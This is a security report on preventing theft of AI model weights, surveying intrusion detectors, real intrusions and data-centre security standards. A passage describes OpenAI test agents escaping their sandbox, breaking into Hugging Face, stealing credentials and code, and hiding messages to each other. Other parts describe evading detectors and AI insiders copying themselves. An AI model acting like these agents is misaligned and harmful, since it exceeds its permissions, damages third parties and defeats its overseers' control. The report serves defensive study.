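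The study provides little evidence from real attacks. It covers only two, and the researchers chose both from alarms raised by their own rule-based system, so they could not have included attacks that the rules missed.

### Intruders who imitate normal activity

None of the tests described so far involved an intruder trying to fool the detector. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* by surrounding an attack with activity that made its part of the provenance graph resemble a harmless program's. They evaded the provenance-graph detectors every time on public test data without changing the attack itself, and showed that the method was feasible in live attacks.

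Such an intruder needs to know roughly what the detector classifies as normal, which an APT could learn during months inside a company. An intruder who has just arrived might have to guess, and a wrong guess could lead to detection. Even so, a detector that performs well against DARPA's attackers may perform badly against someone who has studied it.

### Detectors built on language models

A language model can learn the usual order of events in a log much as it learns the order of words. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a model with only 0.85 million parameters, trained on harmless OpTC events from 12 computers. It flagged 63.4% of attack events on average and no harmless events from the training period, but caught fewer attack events when the attackers were more sophisticated.

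Other researchers use large commercial models to investigate alarms from a conventional detector. OCR-APT was the first complete system of this kind. Zheng and colleagues found that its reports described standard monitoring tools on the DARPA machines as an attacker's reconnaissance, because the model had no information about what was normal there. Their system, ANCHOR, gives the model a description of normal activity on the network and a record of the evidence it has already confirmed. With the same language model, OCR-APT identified 7 of 16 known traces of an attack in one recording. ANCHOR identified 14, but assigned only 6 of the 16 to the right stage of the attack. On Android recordings, ANCHOR found 3 of 14 traces in one case and 7 of 18 in another.

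*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on short log excerpts. The models did best at recognising stolen data leaving a machine. GPT-5 found both cases from OpTC with no false alarms, and all five cases that the researchers staged themselves, with three false alarms. When the task was to judge whether OpTC excerpts showed any attack, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless excerpts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the models had an easier job than a detector, because the researchers had already selected the part of the log to read.

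### Whether AI servers are easier to monitor

In their classic paper *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used the anomaly detectors that researchers kept publishing. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't, which is what an anomaly detector has to do. Traffic also varies so much, even within one network, that a stable picture of normal activity is hard to learn. Finally, mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in an application like book recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

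The usual reply is to choose a narrower task, as Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended. A detector for one kind of machine with one job has less variety to learn, and inference servers are a plausible candidate because their work is regular. The finding by Liu and colleagues gives this some indirect support, because if scripted activity makes detection easier on a test network, regular activity should make it easier on a real one.

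But detectors don't always work well on machines whose activity is regular. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, four of the five detectors were worse at separating harmless from malicious activity on a Linux cloud server than on a Windows computer, although both machines had done little beyond starting up during training. The server's log consisted mostly of programs starting and stopping, which gave the detectors little to learn from, and the attack on the server was also quieter.

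The public recordings in these studies cover office computers, general-purpose servers and Android devices. None comes from an AI inference cluster, so nobody has used them to measure how well a detector would work on the machines that hold model weights. The recorded attacks are also short. Anand and colleagues found only two usable cases of data theft in OpTC, with excerpts lasting 20 and 60 seconds, whereas a careful thief might spread the transfer of terabytes over months.

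Provenance graphs may also lack the information needed to catch a weight thief. They show that a program sent data over a connection, which an inference server does routinely, but not whether an answer contains hidden weights. Cheng and colleagues exclude such covert channels from what Kairos is meant to detect, because system logs typically don't capture them. They also assume that the intruder can't tamper with the operating system or its logs, but an intruder with full control of an inference server could tamper with both.

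## Reports of real intrusions, including at AI companies

Companies that find an intruder in their systems often hire outside investigators, whose records are some of the best evidence on how defences perform against real attackers. The best-known collection comes from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Its annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks during 2025.

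### How long intruders stay and who finds them

Mandiant measures dwell time from the first evidence of an attacker to the attacker's discovery. The median for 2025 was 14 days, but the figure varies with who discovers the attacker.

| Who discovered the intrusion | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
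| The attacker, usually by sending a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

In 2011 the overall median was 416 days, and organisations discovered only 6% of intrusions themselves. Better detection probably explains part of the improvement, but so does the growth of ransomware, because criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand payment have to announce themselves. The executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), says that victims first heard from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases. Someone who has stolen a model and wants to keep using it has no reason to tell the owner.

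Espionage cases are a better guide to weight theft, and their median dwell time was 122 days. The median was the same for North Koreans who got in by taking remote IT jobs under false identities. Four months would be long enough for some slow thefts, such as the hypothetical one at 30 gigabytes a day, which took 50 days. But a real thief would also need time to reach the right server, and some espionage cases are much shorter than the median.

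Mandiant's statistics include only intrusions that somebody discovered and that led the victim to hire Mandiant. They leave out intrusions that companies quickly dealt with on their own, which probably makes the median too long. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes it too short. The second gap is likely to matter more for intrusions by a state that wants to remain hidden.

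Undiscovered intrusions could put the true median well above the published 14 days. If 40 intrusions stayed hidden for every 60 discovered, and all 40 lasted longer than any of the 60, the median of all 100 would be about the fiftieth-shortest discovered intrusion. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, an intrusion at the equivalent point in the ranking lasted between one and six months. Nobody knows the true proportion of hidden intrusions, so a developer can't use the published median to estimate how long a typical state-backed intruder would last in its network.

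In the same records, software flaws were the most common entry point, at 32% of the cases in which Mandiant could identify one, followed by phone calls that tricked employees, at 11%. Installing updates promptly is not enough to keep out attackers who exploit software flaws. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attackers routinely start using flaws before the manufacturer has released a fix.

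### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an espionage campaign that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The intruders broke into American law firms, technology companies and providers of online software. The paper attributes the intrusions to a group it calls UNC5221 and closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. Their main backdoor, BRICKSTORM, is a hidden program that lets them send commands to a compromised machine. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, far longer than in the median intrusion. A few very long stays may have raised that average, but it still exceeds the time many companies keep their logs.

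Investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders got in, because the logs from that period no longer existed. In at least one case the intruders exploited a flaw the manufacturer didn't yet know about. The surviving evidence pointed to appliances at the edge of the network, such as the equipment that lets employees connect from home. These appliances can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the monitoring software that companies install on each computer and rely on heavily. Many companies also leave the appliances out of their equipment lists and central logs. Even a detector that scored perfectly in the laboratory would have missed activity on these appliances, because it would have received no data from them.

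The intruders moved from the appliances to vCenter, a program companies use to manage virtual machines (computers simulated in software). They signed in with valid passwords, which their malware had probably captured on the appliances. In at least two cases they cloned virtual machines that held passwords or identity records. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran, but they could still copy files from the clones' disks. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, vCenter took less than five minutes to make the clone, and the intruders deleted it within half an hour of starting.

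The same method could copy a checkpoint from a virtual machine, but an encrypted checkpoint would be useless without its key. BRICKSTORM's operators also looked for keys. On one system, they repeatedly visited a vault of stored credentials, and investigators found traces consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts everything in such a vault.

They most often sought email, reading the mailboxes of developers, system administrators, and people whose work touched on China's economic and espionage interests. In several cases they also signed in to a company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. Mailboxes and code are usually far smaller than a leading model's weights, so although the group could stay hidden for a year, these intrusions don't show that it could have moved terabytes unnoticed.

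Lists of known indicators were almost useless against this campaign. Across its investigations, Mandiant never saw the group reuse a malware sample or a control server's domain name. Several organisations found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for characteristic patterns in its code. In some cases only the backups still contained it, because the intruders had removed it from the live machines. At one victim, they installed a fresh copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay dormant until a date months later, so removing only the known copies would have let them back in.

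Yoder and colleagues recommend hunting for behaviour instead, starting with a complete list of appliances. The network address through which staff manage an appliance should rarely connect to the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer, so any other outbound connection from it is very suspicious. This anomaly is much easier to define than unusual activity on an employee's laptop, and looking for it fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to give detectors narrow tasks. But it helps only if the company logs the connections and keeps the logs long enough. Mandiant reports that many organisations keep logs for just 90 days to save money, and even 360 days would not cover an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

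### Salt Typhoon and the theft of code from F5

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that intruders linked to China had stolen customers' call records from several such companies, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The NSA's 2025 advisory traces this kind of activity back to at least 2021. This suggests that the intruders had years to work in some networks, although the date is for the campaign and not for any one victim.

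Mandiant tracks a group it calls UNC5807, which overlaps with Salt Typhoon. According to Kutscher, the group deliberately targets routers and other network devices that lack EDR. Many of these devices can record the traffic that passes through them, a feature engineers use to diagnose faults. An intruder can use it to collect data and unencrypted passwords without touching the servers at either end, so monitoring software on those servers has nothing to detect.

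If a developer sends weights unencrypted from storage to an inference server inside its own data centre, an intruder who controls a router on the way can copy them without access to either machine. The intruder would still have to send the copy out of the network. Encryption in transit, which RAND requires from its second security level up, would protect the weights between the two machines.

The makers of network equipment are targets too. F5, an American company whose BIG-IP products manage traffic for many large companies and government agencies, discovered intruders on 9 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that the intruders had gained "long-term, persistent access" and stolen parts of the BIG-IP source code, along with details of flaws that F5 was still working on. People familiar with the matter blamed Chinese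 state-backed hackers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025). Knowledge of these flaws could help the thieves enter the networks of F5's customers, who would have no update to install until F5 fixed them. F5 disclosed the breach to the public 67 days after discovering it.

### Incidents at AI companies

Most known thefts from AI companies did not involve finished weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This was a conventional attack, but the public doesn't know how the intruder got in or how they were detected. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce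 it publicly.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google and did not need to break in. According to American prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and eventually took more than a thousand, which described Google's chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. Ding copied text into the Notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a later batch of uploads in December 2023 and then found the earlier ones in its records, some 19 months after they began. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The charges did not concern model weights, and his method would not work for them because they can't be pasted into a notes program.

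In April 2026 the press reported that people had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation through a contractor, a conventional route for intrusions. The reports described people using the model, not copying it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

The two break-ins at Fireworks AI also followed conventional routes, but the first came closer to weight theft, because the intruders reached some customers' incomplete models. In 2025, Mandiant saw several espionage groups break into service providers to steal data from the providers' customers. In one case, a group thought to be UNC5221 compromised an online software provider, then broke into an American legal organisation and a government body.

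### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most publicly documented intrusion took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. AI agents carried it out without human direction while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both able to run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, where they could get software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted internally. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test.

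| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet through Artifactory; an internal OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; the staff on call trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After Artifactory breaks down, responders find the compromise, take the service offline and withdraw the agents' credentials |
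| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again through flaws that OpenAI did not know about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

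The agents were a new kind of intruder, but their attack followed familiar stages. They found user credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers run their commands when it processed the file. They collected credentials from that server and used them to reach others. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator rights in several clusters. They also used stolen VPN credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. This got them around the restrictions on its code repositories, which had worked until then but gave stolen credentials the same access as legitimate ones.

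The agents took four private code repositories, production credentials and some private data. They encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded it to a public dataset on Hugging Face. They used another public dataset to send commands to the compromised servers and receive the results. A list of suspicious internet addresses would hardly have helped, because Hugging Face's servers normally connect to Hugging Face. But these transfers were tiny compared with the weights of a large model. The agents also downloaded a 731-megabyte file, but the published Kimi K3 weights are about 2,100 times larger.

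Anomaly detection caught this intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security alarms, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. This is a better result than most of the laboratory tests would suggest, but the agents were easy to notice. They carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's own timeline. A patient state group would try to make far fewer mistakes. The intrusion also spread over a weekend, and a faster response might have stopped it sooner. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

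Language models also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work it estimates would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

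OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm two weeks before the intrusion. The staff on call on 27 June investigated and correctly identified the source, but an ExploitGym run is supposed to contain attacks, which gave them an innocent explanation. After the breakdown in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been using Artifactory to leave each other messages and share credentials. The alarm on 19 July came six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face, and it concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The failure came after the alarms, so more sensitive detectors would not have fixed it.

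Neither company's account of the intrusion lists model weights among the stolen items. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site, but that finding does not address whether private models were copied. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a computing cluster within the company's own systems and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets. A weight thief would want this access because such services can hold encryption keys. OpenAI later moved all saved versions of the research model and its close relatives to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

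### The absence of a confirmed theft

By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the complete weights of a leading closed model over a network. RAND had counted two leaks by 2024, and neither required a break-in. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted a copy online. Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked its model.

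This record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. If the thief stays in the network longer than the developer keeps logs, investigators may find the intruder but not learn what data left the network. Companies that discover a theft may also keep it quiet. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI became public more than a year later, and only because people told a newspaper about it. A government that stole a model would have good reasons to use it in secret.

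The absence of reported thefts is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose a theft has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, and someone initially considers one theft and no theft equally likely. After hearing of no case, they should lower their estimate that a theft has happened from 50% to about 44%. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against frequent theft. If there had been ten thefts, each with the same independent chance of exposure, the probability that all ten would have stayed secret is only about 11%.

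How likely a theft is to become public also depends on the thief. Criminals who want to sell a stolen model have to tell buyers about it, and anyone who posts one online makes the theft obvious, as happened with Meta's model. A state that runs the model in its own data centres reveals much less. The public record is therefore better evidence that no criminal has stolen and sold a leading closed model than that no intelligence service has a copy.

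## Expert comparisons of security standards with AI data centres

There is no confirmed theft of a leading closed model to study, so specialists have had to work out how someone would steal one and which existing defences would stop them. RAND started with the possible attacks, while later analyses looked for places where AI data centres don't fit common security standards.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal weights

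RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. The researchers collected candidates from published work and from 32 interviewees, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. They accepted a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They also accepted some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

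| Group | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking employees, guessing passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Exploiting flaws in sign-in or encryption software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Using a wrong setting or a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
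| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading a machine's radio emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromising a product or service the company uses |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired |

Sixteen of the 38 attack vectors involve software flaws, credentials, suppliers or people with access, and seven more involve weaknesses in access controls that banks also face. Only five are specific to AI. Two of these, model extraction and distillation, don't require a break-in. The other three are flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate tampering with that software, and prompts that cause a connected program to run an attacker's commands.

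RAND then asked the experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each of its five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection, taking into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score for stolen passwords doesn't mean that a password alone would be enough to steal them.

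Repeated attempts also improve a thief's chances, which matters because the states behind OC4 operations mount such operations routinely. If each operation independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time.

The researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The final scores roughly approximate the centre of expert opinion, since many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The researchers disregarded any expert's view that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

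RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels, adding a defence against a vector at the lowest level where the matching attackers score above 1. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs to defend against those eight only if it wants to stop states. Less capable attackers can presumably use most of the other 30.

The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and about the abilities of OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and human spies, and about OC4 and OC5. Two of the most disputed vectors were side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use, and large stocks of software flaws unknown to the manufacturers. The scores are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that worry developers most. RAND thinks the scores are more likely to be too low than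 too high, because many of its national security experts said that the public never learns of most top-level state attacks.

The experts agreed about insiders, and most also agreed that nobody could say with confidence how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. These judgements date from 2024, before AI agents could carry out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Such agents have probably made some attack vectors feasible for smaller groups than RAND assumed.

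### Six gaps in common standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the design of data centres that train leading models. It examines whether the standards cover the attacks these data centres face, as a developer might expect, since most of the attacks are familiar. The standards include SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls; ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard; and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess service companies.

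The analysis found that the writers of these standards did not have AI training in mind. It still describes many of the standards' controls as foundational and recommends building on them. Most of the six gaps it identifies occur where a standard assumes equipment, traffic or assets that differ from those in a training cluster.

The first difference between AI data centres and ordinary corporate networks is their internal traffic. Companies usually inspect data at the edge of a network and between its zones. In a training cluster, thousands of accelerators (specialised AI chips) constantly exchange results so that they keep working on the same model. This traffic is too heavy for ordinary inspection equipment, and a barrier between two groups of chips could slow the whole training run. A developer can still put a barrier around the cluster, but an intruder who gets inside will meet fewer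 obstacles than in a well-segmented office network.

The systems that administer the cluster are another weak point. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine, watch its temperature and change its startup settings remotely. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that these controllers work independently of the server's operating system. Security software on the server may therefore miss an intruder who controls one, much as such software missed the BRICKSTORM intruders on network appliances. The controllers share a management network, so a compromise can spread across the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating this network and protecting it as strictly as the company's most privileged systems.

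Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, is a gap for a similar reason. Accelerators, network cards and switches all have their own, so an intruder has many places to hide code that remains after a disk is wiped. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres. A developer could ask manufacturers for better protection, but has little leverage because few companies make the necessary chips. Some other components come from China, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments identify them and move their production to more trusted places.

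Checkpoints are hard to classify under existing standards, because each is both a backup and a portable copy of the model. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a training program can't simply save fewer checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation wants developers to name checkpoints as critical assets and treat the places that store them as highly privileged systems.

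Responding to an intrusion is also more expensive than in an office. If a training run cost $200 million, roughly the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, and lasted 100 days, each idle day would waste about $2 million. The three to five days offline that CISA expected of agencies after the SolarWinds campaign would cost $6 million to $10 million. That may be worth paying to protect a leading model, but the security team would have to request the shutdown based on an alarm that could be false. The volume of internal traffic also makes good evidence harder to collect.

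The last gap is in protection against emanations, the radio signals and power fluctuations that electronic equipment gives off. A well-equipped spy nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them, and few standards outside classified government work require adequate protection. Terabytes of weights would be very hard to collect this way, but the key to an encrypted checkpoint would be easier because it is typically only 32 bytes.

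The comparison covers only training centres with a single owner and a single user, and leaves out the more exposed inference servers. It also compares designs with documents, so it can identify a missing requirement but can't measure how much a thief would gain from the omission.

NIST researchers Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already adapted its controls, and also found that AI data centres lack established security standards and guidelines. Their analysis does not cover buildings, suppliers or staff. They expect zero trust to prevent the theft of a model even when an intruder has compromised one component, which is more optimistic than the evidence supports. If that component is an inference server with the weights in its memory, checking every request to other systems does little to protect the weights.

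### NIST's unfinished guidance

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting SP 800-53 through an overlay, a document that keeps the general controls but adds requirements for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST announced a project to write such overlays, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It aimed to publish the first draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

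In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of its planned overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI. In late October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed no newer document. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Of the five planned overlays, the one for AI developers is the most relevant to weight theft, but the page lists no draft of it.

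A second project applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It produced a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. Experts discussed the text in three online sessions in April and May. The project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Guidance on incidents is at an even earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. The tasks it identified include updating NIST's incident response guidelines and exploring new resources for model developers. Until NIST finishes this work, developers have to do their own adapting of general advice such as that of Nelson and colleagues.

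### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, drafted its own standard rather than wait for NIST. It wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. It keeps NIST's wording for some 40 controls from SP 800-53 and adds guidance to each. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and developers would also need most of the usual high-security controls.

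The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several of a developer's sites through encrypted lines, but staff can use it only from rooms built to standards adapted from those of American intelligence agencies. These rooms have no wireless devices, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Linwei Ding's method at Google would not have worked on such a network, because he needed a laptop that could both open the files and reach the internet.

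Nothing on the isolated network is open to the public, which is a serious limitation for a company that sells access to its models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that uses its best models to automate its own research, and their design offers no way to also serve those models to customers over the internet. The inference servers that RAND expected to be online at all hours would need a different solution.

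Within the network, the weights stay in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying a model's internals all take place there because they need direct access to the weights. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They have to submit it to be tested and cryptographically signed, so that a machine can confirm that somebody approved that exact code. Quick experiments run outside, on confined machines that don't hold the protected weights.

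The following controls show how the draft builds on NIST's catalogue.

| NIST control | NIST's general requirement | Addition for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10) | Prevent exfiltration and test the defences | Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave |
| SC-7(21) | Isolate selected parts of a system | Each enclave is in one building, with no direct network link to another |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt data in transit | Chips encrypt data they send each other; links between sites pass through two devices from different makers |
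| SC-28(3) | Protect encryption keys | Each accelerator stores keys where its host computer can't read them |
| SC-49 | Separate security zones in hardware | The accelerator decides whether the host may read its memory |
| SI-7(10) | Protect startup firmware | Accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer |
| SI-7(15) | Authenticate software before installation | Accelerators check the signature on all code before running it |

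The upload limit is the clearest example of a new method for an existing control. NIST's notes on preventing exfiltration recommend monitoring, inspecting traffic and disconnecting unneeded links. Most of these measures depend on recognising a theft or a suspicious connection. A hardware cap on uploads slows even an undetected thief, provided that the weights are much larger than the data researchers need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues require other controls where that isn't the case, and they leave the actual limit to each developer. Staff can use less of the allowance by summarising results inside the enclave or removing a model's reasoning text from its answers. Guo and Tomlinson also briefly suggest rate limits for some high-security data centres.

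Requiring signed code does not fully protect the weights inside an accelerator. A workload consists of many small operations, and an intruder who controls the host computer might run approved ones in an order that copies the weights out. The accelerator's firmware could allow only approved sequences, or engineers could combine operations into larger units and verify that no combination of these units leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues consider both approaches promising but don't know whether either would be practical for ordinary training and research.

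They also note that current chips fall short of the requirements. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on protected hardware in the host's processor, and manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. New security features have to be in the design before a chip goes into production, so a developer that wants them in 2028 has to negotiate for them years earlier.

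The draft requires shielded racks for systems that process the protected models, to limit emanations. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation across a wide range of frequencies, enough to reduce a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. It is still unclear whether developers need that much.

Under two-person rules, sensitive operations on weights or their keys need approval from two authorised people, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance. A developer might enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in a secure room. Everyone else, including staff with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort.

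The company grants these clearances and assigns every job to one of five levels. All employees fill in a questionnaire modelled on the form for US government clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, while custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

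Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, which may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They argue that defences against states would also stop much of this. The intrusion at Hugging Face four months later showed why they might be concerned, although OpenAI's agents were not trying to take their own weights. The first draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

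### Which controls carry over

The table sorts seven common controls by how much a developer would need to change them. None of the analyses rates controls in exactly this way, so the sorting is a judgement based on all of them.

| Control | Carries over unchanged | Carries over with changes | No conventional equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Prompt updates for laptops, servers and cloud software | Firmware updates across thousands of chips and controllers, timed around training runs | None |
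| Credentials | Second sign-in checks, least privilege, separate administrator accounts | The strictest protection for checkpoint stores and management controllers; chips that prove their identity | None |
| Segmentation | Barriers between office systems and the cluster | Isolation of the whole cluster, with fewer barriers inside | An upload limit based on the size of the weights |
| Logging | Records of sign-ins, cloud activity and ordinary programs | Records of requests and answers; selective monitoring of traffic between chips | Checks for weights hidden in a model's answers |
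| Insider controls | Two-person approval, suspension of suspicious accounts | Vetting close to a government clearance, from private sources | Protection against the model itself |
| Encryption | Encryption of stored files and network links | Encryption between chips, with keys the host can't read | Protection against approved chip operations that leak weights in combination |
| Incident response | Preserving evidence, containment, removing every foothold | Rules for halting a training run and checking its checkpoints | None; nobody can recall a stolen model |

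Some of the boundaries between conventional security and the additional measures for protecting weights are debatable. Companies already limit bandwidth to prevent congestion, for example, but they don't usually set the limit so that a particular file would take too long to send. Two-person approval works as it does elsewhere, although a developer has to decide which of many daily operations on checkpoints are sensitive enough to need it.

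Patching and protecting credentials require the fewest new ideas, and they protect against entry routes that Mandiant sees constantly. Most measures in the last column apply once an intruder has reached the weights. A developer that neglected the ordinary controls would rely on those measures far more often. An intruder with administrator rights might switch off an upload limit enforced only in software, which is a good reason to enforce it in separate hardware, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

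### Cost, speed and the limits of private security

Strict security would be expensive, and Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost. In a separate study of how the US government might promote better security at AI companies, RAND warned that excessively strict requirements could limit innovation, hurt American competitiveness and make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

A developer doesn't have to protect every model to the same standard, which answers part of this objection. The SL5 controls apply only to models above a capability threshold, and a small firm may never train one. A larger firm can prepare the buildings and hardware now but postpone the most disruptive restrictions until it has such a model. However, each developer sets its own threshold, and a developer racing a competitor has a reason to set it high. RAND raises the same concern about self-regulation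 in general.

The effect on research is harder to dismiss, because engineers who are used to trying an idea immediately would have to wait for tests and a signature before their code could access the weights. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the delay by keeping as much work as possible outside the enclaves, where the rules on new code are looser. This would help someone testing a small model more than someone examining the internals of the largest one.

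The SL5 rules could make training across several sites impossible. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre to train a model together. The SL5 rules would prohibit a direct network link between enclaves and require large transfers to be made on encrypted disks. If a training step took ten seconds and couriers exchanged disks once a day, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative possibility, acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules, and ask for better ideas.

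Answering requests securely may be easier, at least for some users. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build such centres today with proven technology. Because the centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would suit government analysts much better than the millions of people who use a public chatbot.

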